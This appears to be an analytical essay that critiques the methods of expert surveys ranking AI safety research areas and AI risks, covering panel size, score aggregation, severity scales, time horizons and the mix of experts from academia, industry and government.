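| 58 | Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |

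Only 76 areas have a rank, because the other 29 received too few ratings. The unranked areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. The survey has no finding about them, so their absence doesn't imply a low score.

O'Brien and colleagues also published a list of the 15 most promising areas, which they say includes only those averaging at least 4 on both questions. But two of the 15 averaged below 4 on tractability, and the list omits the areas ranked 16th and 19th, which meet the criterion. The list appears to consist of the 15 areas with the highest promise scores.

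Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, about half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. Only one gave government as their main affiliation. Most (84%) had computer science or machine learning as their main expertise. These specialists are well placed to judge what $10 million would buy in their own field. They may know less about whether a solution would prevent a disaster, since that also depends on attackers, company managers and regulators.

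Respondents chose which categories to rate, so a different small panel rated each part of the list. All six areas on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues read as a sign of growing concern about such systems. But none of the six had more than seven ratings, probably from much the same people, who had chosen that category because it was their field. Researchers may overrate their own field, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether these respondents did. Researchers don't always do this, since the three people who rated research on the mathematical behavior of neural network training put its importance at only 2.00.

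The same pattern makes another of the survey's findings less impressive. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but people who rate ten areas in a field they chose will usually find at least one worth funding.

Respondents disagreed most about AI systems built so that engineers can prove they are safe. Twelve people rated this area's importance, with an average of 3.92 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is large on a five-point scale. Four of the ten most divisive areas were in hardware and infrastructure security, but only six or seven people rated each, so one sceptic could account for much of the disagreement. Respondents agreed most about detecting hidden abilities, which ranked sixth and had the most ratings of any area. A funder has better reason to trust that ranking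 than a first place based on three or four ratings.

### How many ratings make a ranking stable

All three people who rated the importance of forecasting new abilities gave it a 5. At least one other person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given it a 3 for importance, the average would have fallen to 18 / 4 = 4.50 and the promise score to 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13, level with tests of hacking ability in fifth place. An extra 3 for importance would have reduced the score for detecting hidden abilities, which had 16 ratings, by only 0.34.

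A standard error shows roughly how far an average is likely to be from the one that a much larger group of similar experts would give. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.5 for four ratings, 0.25 for 16 and 0.14 for 50. The average importance scores of the top six areas all lie between 4.38 and 5.00, so four ratings are too few to rank them. When three people all give the same score, the standard deviation and standard error are both zero, but this is little evidence that a fourth person would agree.

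Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), another paper in the CHNRI series, tested how many scorers a stable ranking needs, using an exercise in which 91 experts had scored 205 research ideas on newborn health. For each panel size from 15 to 90, they drew 1,000 random panels from the 91, sometimes including the same person more than once, and compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the full group's. By chance alone, the two lists would share about two ideas.

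| Scorers | Ideas shared with the full group's top 20 (median) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

The order of all 205 ideas stabilized with fewer scorers, and its correlation with the full group's order reached 0.95 at 45 scorers. Rudan writes that adding scorers beyond about 45 to 55 no longer changes the ranking by a statistically significant amount, and that an independent group has replicated the result. But even with 55 scorers, a typical panel missed five of the full group's top 20 ideas. Yoshida and colleagues had data from only one exercise, and they admit that their standard for stability, 15 of the top 20 ideas matching, was arbitrary.

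No area in the survey of AI research had more than 16 ratings, even though the survey's 53 respondents would seem to meet this standard. To get 45 assessments of each of the 105 areas, with each person assessing about ten, the organisers would have needed about 460 respondents, which means about 4,500 invitations at the same response rate. The 546 assessments they received would have been enough for 12 areas. The comparison is rough because CHNRI scorers answer different questions, but it suggests that organisers who can't find more experts should shorten the list.

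They could also ask everyone to rate everything, but the extra ratings might be worth little. Rudan describes an experiment in which about 200 people from the same specialism gave numerical answers to factual questions. Their average answers were close to the truth in their own field, less accurate on general knowledge, and entirely inaccurate in somebody else's specialism. Letting people with low confidence withdraw improved the results. That supports asking experts to rate only what they know, even though a small panel will then produce few ratings for each item.

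A stable ranking can also depend on who took part. In the newborn health exercise, scorers in rich countries and those in poorer ones shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas. Some of that gap comes from splitting the panel into smaller groups, but Yoshida and colleagues thought the two groups probably also held different views.

### What multiplying the averages assumes

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages because they wanted areas that do well on both. The product would estimate the good done by $10 million if importance measured the harm a full solution would prevent, tractability measured how much of the solution the money would buy, and half a solution prevented half the harm. But the ratings measure agreement, and a 4 doesn't mean twice as much agreement as a 2. An area that everyone considers useless but easy still scores 1 × 5 = 5. Some security measures also do little until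 nearly complete, because an attacker needs only one way in.

Multiplying averages can also misrepresent what people think. Suppose one person rates an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5. Multiplying each person's ratings gives a promise score of 5 for both people, so the average score is 5. Averaging the ratings first gives 3 for importance and 3 for tractability, which multiply to 9. The two methods give different results whenever people's importance and tractability ratings are correlated.

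The single score also doesn't show why an area ranked low. Access control and provably safe systems both scored 13.06. Access control had high importance but low tractability, so it may need a larger budget. Provably safe systems had middling averages because the panel was split, so a funder might want to hear both sides before funding it.

Neither question covers an area's current funding, although the cost-effectiveness formula of Gekker and colleagues includes the number of groups working on it. The promise score also can't reflect harm that the research itself might do. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could also speed up the development of risky abilities.

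### What a two-year limit leaves out

Research that needs six years to produce measurable results will score badly on a question about a two-year period, even if it is certain to succeed. CHNRI exercises show a similar effect over longer periods. Of the first 50, 37 covered benefits within ten years, and research on getting existing treatments to people often ranked highest. Rudan and colleagues report that basic research did well in exercises that covered more than ten years and dealt with problems that have hardly any effective treatment, such as dementia.

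The time limit doesn't explain every low rank in the AI survey. Research on the theoretical limits of transformers, the design behind most language models, scored 3.67 for tractability, higher than any of the nine hard areas in the table. It ranked 70th because it scored only 2.33 for importance, and the importance question has no time limit. Respondents apparently thought progress was possible but wouldn't prevent much severe harm.

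The limits on time and money matter more for the security areas. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes over two to five years for work such as supply-chain security. That may well be right, but respondents judged only what $10 million would do in two years, not whether $100 million would do better. An organiser could ask the tractability question twice, once with $10 million over two years and once with $100 million over ten. An area whose score rises from 2 to 5 is a good prospect for a government, while one that stays at 2 may need a new idea more than money.

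### Making experts choose

An expert using a rating scale can rate everything as important. Of the 76 ranked areas, 40 had an average importance of 4 or more. Knowing that more than half the areas are important doesn't much help a funder who can afford five projects.

Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, requires each person to pick the most and least important of a few candidates at a time, usually four or five. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as most important and D as least, the organiser learns the order of every pair except B and C, which is five of the six. Each candidate appears several times, alongside different candidates. The simplest score subtracts the number of times people chose a candidate as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divides the result by the number of times it appeared. A candidate shown 40 times, with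 18 choices as best and 6 as worst, scores (18 − 6) / 40 = 0.30. People who tend to rate everything generously get no extra influence, because they must pick a worst candidate each time they pick a best one.

The method works poorly for a long list. If 105 areas each appeared three times in sets of five, one person would have to judge 63 sets, many of them full of areas they knew nothing about. Twenty areas in sets of four would take only 15 sets. Best-worst scores are also relative. The winner on a list of bad ideas can score as highly as the winner on a list of good ones, so the organiser still needs a rating question to learn whether the top candidates are worth funding.

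Dividing a fixed budget also forces people to choose, and shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. At a World Health Organization meeting in 2009, 16 people from funding agencies ranked the top ten research priorities for each of five causes of child death by how likely their agencies were to fund them. They then divided an imaginary $100 among the priorities. Average ranks ran from 3.7 to 7.2, while average amounts ran from $2.50 to $20.10, so the favourites stood out much more in the dollar amounts than in the ranks. The funders were predicting what their agencies would support, which may differ from what would do the most good.

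For a list as long as the AI survey's, these methods are probably best used in a second stage. Specialists could first rate the areas they know. A wider panel could then read a short account of each of the 15 or 20 highest-rated areas and make forced choices among them.

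## Asking how severe and how likely each risk is

O'Brien and colleagues asked which research would do most to prevent severe harm, but not how likely each kind of harm was. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts in their Delphi study that question. They say most earlier surveys covered the danger from AI as a whole, and few compared one AI risk with another. Their experts answered in probabilities, whose size depends heavily on how the researchers worded the scale, even though probabilities look more exact than ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the sharpest criticism of the wording came from panel members.

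### Three rounds with 272 experts

The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a database whose compilers found 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. The 24 range from present harms, such as fraud, to mostly future ones, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals. A few, such as a race between AI developers, are conditions that make other harms more likely.

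To join the panel, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The researchers emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a self-nomination form online and used their professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes. They invited 826 people by those routes, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the panel's 272 members, about 40% of the panel came by the other two routes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

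Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew, about eight each on average. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, far more than the three or four who rated some of O'Brien and colleagues' top research areas. In both cases, a different group judged each item.

In the first round, in September 2025, experts gave ratings and could explain their reasons. In October, they saw charts of the group's answers, other members' anonymous comments, and a language model's summaries of those comments, and could then revise their ratings. They repeated this process in November. To save time, the survey filled in each person's earlier answers, which also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. A total of 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

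### A scale from minor injuries to a million deaths

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. An expert who saw a one-in-five chance of the worst level gave it 20 points. Spreading the points records uncertainty that a single rating would leave out. The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, adapting the descriptions from existing frameworks. The table shows four of them. The other six are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, discrimination, and violations of human and civil rights.

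| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to a million people |
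| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than a million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Global loss of privacy |

The lower severity levels suit a single accident better than forecasts that covered five years and, for several panel members, included losses around the world. One member pointed out that a lawyer who files a brief full of citations invented by AI could easily cost a client $10,000. That loss alone rules out "negligible" for overreliance on AI. Another member ruled out everything below "substantial" for competitive dynamics, because suicides had already been linked to chatbots and a single death is enough for level 3.

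A risk certain to kill one person by 2030 and do nothing worse would score 3.00. The highest average in the study was 3.49. A reader who assumes 3 is the middle of a scale that starts at "no harm" will find the scores more alarming than they are.

### What an average severity hides

To get a risk's expected severity, multiply each level's number by its probability and add up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page from the research group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5:

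0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Very different forecasts can produce the same result. Here are two invented ones:

| Level | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 5% | 0% |
| 2. Minor | 15% | 0% |
| 3. Substantial | 35% | 60% |
| 4. Severe | 25% | 40% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 20% | 0% |
| Expected severity | 3.40 | 3.40 |

The wide forecast includes a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, and the narrow one includes none. Suppose the harm is measured in deaths and a typical "severe" outcome kills 10,000 people. The narrow forecast then implies about 4,000 expected deaths. The wide one implies at least 200,000 from catastrophes alone, but a catastrophe is only one step above a severe outcome on the scale.

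The study's results show a milder version of this. The table lists the five risks with the highest expected severity if nobody takes extra measures. The last column shows the chance of catastrophe if companies and governments take them.

| Risk | Experts who said they knew it | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
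| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same expected severity, but dangerous capabilities are about five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. The experts gave AI systems with goals of their own about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the chance they gave false information, yet these systems are missing from the top five. Someone whose job is to prevent the worst outcomes should therefore rank risks by the chance of catastrophe.

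The intervals show how much each average might have differed if the researchers had drawn a different panel of similar experts. They are wide enough that the order of the top four is uncertain, and the interval for false information extends below 10%. The intervals don't account for mistakes that most experts share or for the effects of the wording.

The risks in the table also overlap, so adding their probabilities together or treating the top three as separate problems would be a mistake. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. Saeri and colleagues say they chose this list partly because its categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, but acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Competitive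 dynamics could have contributed to the same disaster. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

### Why 18 of 24 risks reached 10%

The study's main finding is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Any of the ten kinds of harm could count as a catastrophe, and the financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach, though many readers will picture a million deaths.

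The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion. They then asked six experts to think aloud while filling in a trial version, and learned that the threshold was too low because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They raised it to $100 billion. Spread over five years, that is still only $20 billion a year, and comments on four of the risks use $20 billion a year as the threshold. According to one comment, AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. An expert who reads the scale this way is expecting present losses to continue rather than forecasting a disaster.

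Another panel member worked out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for one year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society were flourishing. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have focused on money because it is easy to count, and that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%. They say they needed a common scale to compare such different risks and used the best one they could find.

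Raising the threshold for catastrophic financial loss to $100 billion also left a gap, because "severe" still ends at $10 billion. The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, and a panel member asked which one to choose. Suppose an expert sees a 6% chance of losses above $100 billion and a 10% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The expert's estimate for catastrophe is 6% if losses in the gap count as severe and 16% if they count as catastrophic, which puts it on different sides of 10%. The researchers knew about the gap but judged that a sixth level would make the survey more tiring without making it much more precise. They could have closed the gap without adding a level by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

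The problem of comparing different kinds of harm at the same level also arises lower on the scale. An authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", and so does a loss of $100 million, which a large company might easily survive. Saeri and colleagues reply that any comparison across kinds of harm involves such difficult judgements, and that leaving out intangible harms would have been worse. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a scale.

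An organiser could avoid the comparison by asking about each kind of harm separately, but an expert rating eight risks in two scenarios would then have to give 160 forecasts instead of 16. Asking only about deaths and money would take 32, which seems manageable. A funder who wants to prevent mass deaths could then see how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities concerns deaths.

The researchers also didn't specify in their scale or scenarios what to compare the harm with. One panel member gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that fewer of them get transplants and more die. It is unclear whether an expert should count all of those deaths or only the additional deaths compared with the most likely alternative test. The same doubt applies to cybercrime and environmental damage, which were serious problems before AI. In a comment on Slattery's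 post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all causes and not just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may have become associated with risks that it has not increased.

One of the 24 risks is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of the ten kinds of harm applies to AI systems. The researchers told experts to adapt the descriptions for human rights. Some experts rated the suffering of machines, while others rated the damage people might do if they wrongly believed that machines suffer. The researchers left this risk out of their charts and warn against taking its low ratings to mean that it doesn't matter. They still count it when they report that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

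### What the percentages mean

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average probability that experts gave to a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page of results, describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but experts didn't have to choose a single level, so the figure isn't the share who expect a catastrophe. The average also doesn't show what a typical expert thinks. If eight out of ten experts said 5% and two said 87.5%, the average would be 21.5% and the median only 5%.

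The study also doesn't give the chance that AI will cause at least one catastrophe. A press release, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), reported "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI", which turns a finding about each of 18 risks into one about AI as a whole. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues say they didn't ask about this combined probability and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated, so the true figure lies between the two.

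The experts may also all be wrong in the same direction. They know the subject but have no track record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, which is a better reason to trust the experts' ranking of the risks than their percentages.

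They also say that their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard by which 2% would agree with 20%. Forecasting tournaments have given chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters; in one case the threshold was 800 million deaths. Neither comparison shows whether the panel's estimates are accurate.

Saeri and colleagues nevertheless draw a strong conclusion from the figures. They write that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite US government guidelines, including some for dams. A heading in an MIT Sloan article describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". But in a footnote, the researchers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks and "not an objective threshold". A limit designed for dams is a poor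 test of the Delphi study's results, because the failure of a particular dam is a specific event, while a catastrophe in the study could be anything from human extinction to five more years of costly fraud. Slattery is more modest in Burnham's article, saying the researchers claim only that experts think these things deserve attention now, not that they will definitely happen.

### The scenarios and the five-year limit

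The survey defined "business as usual" as existing practices with no additional measures, and its second scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. Expected severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower under pragmatic mitigations for all 24 risks. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

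The comments show that experts understood "pragmatic" very differently. For dangerous capabilities, one expert imagined limits on computing power and compulsory tests before release. For AI systems with goals of their own, another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A third assumed the measures would cover safety but not competition law, so they would do little about power centralisation. Another objected to the term "cost-effective", saying that nobody cuts costs on safety in the nuclear industry. Some of the differences between risks may therefore come from the policies experts had in mind.

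Saeri and colleagues say they deliberately kept the description short. A precise budget, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored experts on a number when even they wouldn't know what it meant in practice, and a detailed policy package would have built in assumptions that many experts would reject. Pilot participants took the phrase to mean realistic measures in the near future. The researchers accept that the short wording added noise. A brief list of example measures might have reduced that noise without naming a budget.

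The order of the questions could matter too. People who forecast a risk first without extra measures and then with them will feel that the second number ought to be lower. One panel member noticed that the estimated chances of overreliance had fallen by about five points, and wondered whether people were simply subtracting a round number. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning half the panel to each scenario, though each half would have to be large enough to give stable averages.

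The researchers chose five years because experts might have focused too much on today's systems over three years, and would have had to guess too much over 10 to 15. Pilot testers agreed. A shorter period lowers the chance of events that take time to happen. One panel member thought catastrophically bad decisions about the rights of AI systems were reasonably likely, but in the 2030s, so most of that concern falls outside the forecast. Comparisons with surveys that cover a different period also need to be adjusted. A 21.5% chance over five years is equivalent to about 4.7% a year, if the risk is the same every year and a catastrophe can happen only once.

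### Top concerns and the case of overreliance

All 272 experts could also choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. If everyone had chosen three at random, 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks received the most votes, from 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. The researchers asked for choices instead of a full ranking because ranking 24 items is tiring and people in the pilot found it artificial beyond the first few.

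Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI and trusting it where mistakes are dangerous, came 8th in this vote but 20th by severity. Only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance could rate its severity, but all 272 could vote for it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have come readily to mind.

The researchers have published their data, so someone could check that suggestion fairly easily by comparing how often the 111 and the 161 voted for overreliance. If the people who know overreliance best voted for it just as often as the others, outsiders' votes couldn't explain the gap.

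The researchers also suggest that the scale misses some of what worries experts. It clearly does for overreliance, because none of its ten kinds of harm covers dependence, loneliness or weaker judgement. A suicide that a chatbot contributed to counts as physical harm, but the scale has no obvious place to record millions of people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves. One expert said they voted for overreliance because it grows silently and is very hard to reverse. The same expert deliberately left out privacy breaches, which they thought were very likely but also likely to be brought under control. This is a sensible way to choose what to worry about, but it doesn't measure how severe the harm will be by 2030.

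Ranking may also exaggerate differences in severity. The top five risks are within 0.05 points of one another on the severity scale, so a tiny change in score can drop a risk several places. An organiser who asks for top concerns should also ask for the reason, with options such as "most severe", "hardest to reverse" and "most neglected", because the votes alone don't show which of these people had in mind.

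### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The experts also rated seven groups, from AI developers to members of the public, on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. Vulnerability combined a group's exposure to AI with how much the group would suffer if the harm occurred. Responsibility combined the group's duty, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

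Experts gave AI users and people affected by AI decisions median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but responsibility ratings of 3 at most. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly received 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power or data seemed least vulnerable, with a rating of 2 for most risks. Experts agreed more at the ends of both scales than in the middle.

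Combining several ideas in one rating makes it hard to interpret. One panel member rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that judges are not responsible for crimes. That expert may have wanted as much regulation as those who answered 5 but understood "responsible" differently. Another argued that attacks on AI systems hurt users but that developers and the companies deploying AI are the ones exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues concede that they didn't separate who could act, who should act and whose failure to act would be decisive. Separate questions would have helped governments, which need to know whether a company is unable to reduce a risk or just not obliged to.

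Experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. They rated information (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), national security and finance as the most vulnerable. Health care had a median of 4 for privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance. A category that combined hotels and food services with charities and religious organisations was among the least vulnerable, with medians of 2 or 3. Those ratings probably reflect mostly what experts think about hotels, so they are a poor guide to the vulnerability of charities. One panel member rated the category higher because it included charities, citing a 2022 cyberattack that exposed the Red Cross's data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

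MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, calls the difference between those who suffer harm and those who should act a "responsibility gap". The same gap exists in aviation and medicine, where strict rules and liability give manufacturers a reason to protect the public. The researchers argue that AI developers face too little of this pressure, because a company that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. This argument comes from economics, not from the ratings, which show only who the experts think is responsible. The experts also didn't rate specific rules or safeguards, so a regulator who agrees with them about who should act still needs other evidence to decide what to require.

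## Choosing members from industry, government and academia

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks, but few of the experts worked for either. The study gives the type of employer for 227 of its 272 experts. Twelve worked in government and nine worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The study reports results only for the panel as a whole, so readers can't tell whether those 21 people agreed with everyone else.

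To avoid this problem, an organiser has to decide who qualifies as an expert, how many members to recruit from each sector, and how to combine their answers if the sectors disagree.

### Who counts as an expert

Organisers usually choose members by their publications, job history or recommendations, and each criterion favours some sectors. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published papers. These people clearly know the subject, but an engineer who protects a company's models, or an official who investigates attacks on them, may never publish. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, only three were policymakers or professionals with equivalent experience.

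Experts could qualify for Saeri and colleagues' panel through their jobs or their contributions to research and policy. Of the 272 members, 228 qualified both ways, 41 only through their jobs, and three only through their contributions. About 85% of the panel had therefore produced at least three substantial works on AI governance and risk. These members had probably thought hard about the survey's questions. Bank fraud investigators and hospital IT managers may see some of the harm first, but few of them have produced that much work on AI governance and risk.

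Recommendations can reach people who don't appear in any database. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They invited people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. Their respondents included retired generals and former intelligence leaders, whom a search of published papers would probably have missed. But people often recommend colleagues who share their interests, and the researchers accept that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

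Most surveys let members judge for themselves whether they know enough to answer a particular question. In the national security survey, 16% of respondents named cybersecurity as a primary area of expertise, but 42 of the 111 (38%) answered the optional cybersecurity questions. Many of them may know the subject well from related work, but a reader who sees "42 cybersecurity experts" will probably assume they specialise in it. An organiser could ask members how many years they have spent on the subject and whether they still work on it, then check whether the specialists answer differently from the rest.

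The right expert also depends on the question. Researchers can judge whether $10 million would advance a technique for monitoring AI agents, but product managers at AI companies may know better whether anyone would use it. Intelligence officers may know how often foreign states try to steal models. None of these experts has special authority to decide whose losses should count most. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable groups, but belonging to one of those groups was not enough to qualify someone for the panel.

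### Matching the field or giving sectors equal voice

A panel can give each sector the same share of seats that it has among all experts. The panel's average answer then estimates what the field thinks, provided the experts who respond resemble those who don't. But nobody has a complete list of experts on AI risk, and each sector's share depends on who counts as an expert. Counting people who build AI models would probably give companies most of the seats, while counting people who write about AI policy would favour universities and think tanks.

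The alternative is to give every sector equal influence, however many experts it has. This makes sense for value judgements, because the number of people a sector employs is no reason to give its values more weight. It may also help when the sectors have to act on the results together. But the organiser still has to decide what counts as a sector. Industry has a quarter of the influence as one of four sectors, but two-fifths if the organiser splits it into AI developers and companies that use AI.

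Neither option is strongly justified for a forecast. If only intelligence officers know how often thieves target AI models, and they hold a quarter of the seats, the best-informed answer gets a quarter of the influence. In that case, organizers should allocate seats according to how much people know about the question. When it is unclear who knows most, a mix of sectors gives some protection, because people from different sectors are less likely to make the same mistakes.

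The three recent studies of AI priorities all drew on more than one sector, in very different proportions.

| Study | Members with a known sector | Academia and research | Industry | Government | Civil society and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 43 of 53 | About half | Most of the other half, together with non-profits | 1 | Counted with industry |
| Saeri and colleagues | 227 of 272 | 102 at universities, 54 at other research organisations | 9 at frontier AI companies, 30 at other companies | 12 | 20 |
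| Gekker and colleagues (workshop) | 14 | Not among the sectors named | Represented | Represented | Represented |

The categories don't match exactly between studies, so a think tank could count as a research organisation in one and as civil society in another. Many people also fit no sector well. Many co-authors on Saeri and colleagues' study served on its panel, and more than 30 co-authors give their affiliation as "Independent", which could describe a consultant to AI companies, a retired official or a researcher between jobs.

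Government members made up only 2% of the known members in one of the two studies that give numbers, and 5% in the other. In Saeri and colleagues' study, each expert rated only about eight of the 24 risks, so the 12 government members would have supplied around four ratings per risk, and the nine people from frontier companies around three. That is too few to show what officials or developers think about a particular risk.

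Officials also have knowledge that is hard to replace. Gekker and colleagues' ten most important projects include a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems and partnerships in which governments and AI companies invest together. Government help with background checks on AI companies' staff is among the ten most cost-effective. A security engineer can explain why these projects matter, but someone who has run a vetting programme will know better how long one takes to set up. Gekker and colleagues asked seven people outside the workshop to estimate the effort each project would need, so an organiser who copies their method should look for government experience in that smaller group too.

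Panels are also limited by where their members come from. In Saeri and colleagues' panel, about 79% of the members whose region is known were from Europe or North America, and only two members were from Africa. Even a panel with a perfect balance of sectors could say little about which harms worry officials in Lagos or Jakarta.

### How self-selection changes the result

Inviting the right mixture of experts doesn't help much if those who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 experts, half of whom consider AI an urgent danger. If 30% of the worried half answer and 10% of the other half do, 150 worried experts and 50 others reply. The response rate is 20%, and worried experts make up 75% of the panel, compared with 50% of those invited. Inviting 10,000 people would produce 2,000 replies at the same rates, but 75% would still come from worried experts.

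According to the foreword to the national security survey, the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for bias in who chose to answer. The survey's section on limitations is more careful and includes a warning about the effects of recruiting through networks.

Selection can also happen within the survey. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts rated risks in their own areas, where they may be especially concerned. Someone who spent five years studying deepfake fraud probably thought it was a serious problem before they started. O'Brien and colleagues sent roughly balanced invitations across research categories, but the replies were unbalanced. They suggest that the many machine learning academics among their respondents may have favoured topics popular in that field,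 while privacy and fairness got too little attention.

An organiser can reduce the problem during recruitment. After looking at the early replies, O'Brien and colleagues invited another 45 experts in categories with few responses. The same approach would work for sectors if the organiser set a target for each and kept inviting people until enough had answered. Payment may attract people who care less about the subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offered $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes, and O'Brien and colleagues say they may offer an incentive next time.

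The remaining bias is harder to measure. One method is to send a single question to people who haven't replied, since they may answer it even if they ignored a 40-minute survey. The question could be how likely they think a major AI disaster is, and their answers could be compared with the panel's. Another method is to compare people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders. If people who needed more reminders are less worried, those who never answered may be even less worried. Saeri and colleagues could also compare the members they invited with those who volunteered, if they know which were which.

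### What surveys have found about sectors

Views in different sectors are easiest to compare when people answer the same question at the same time. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn mainly from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

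A gap of 21 percentage points is large enough to change a mixed panel's result. On a panel of only these two groups, most members would lack confidence if academics held more than about half the seats, and only a minority would if academics held fewer. But the survey can't show which group is right. Company staff may be more confident because they know about safeguards that outsiders never see, or because they find it uncomfortable to think badly of their employers.

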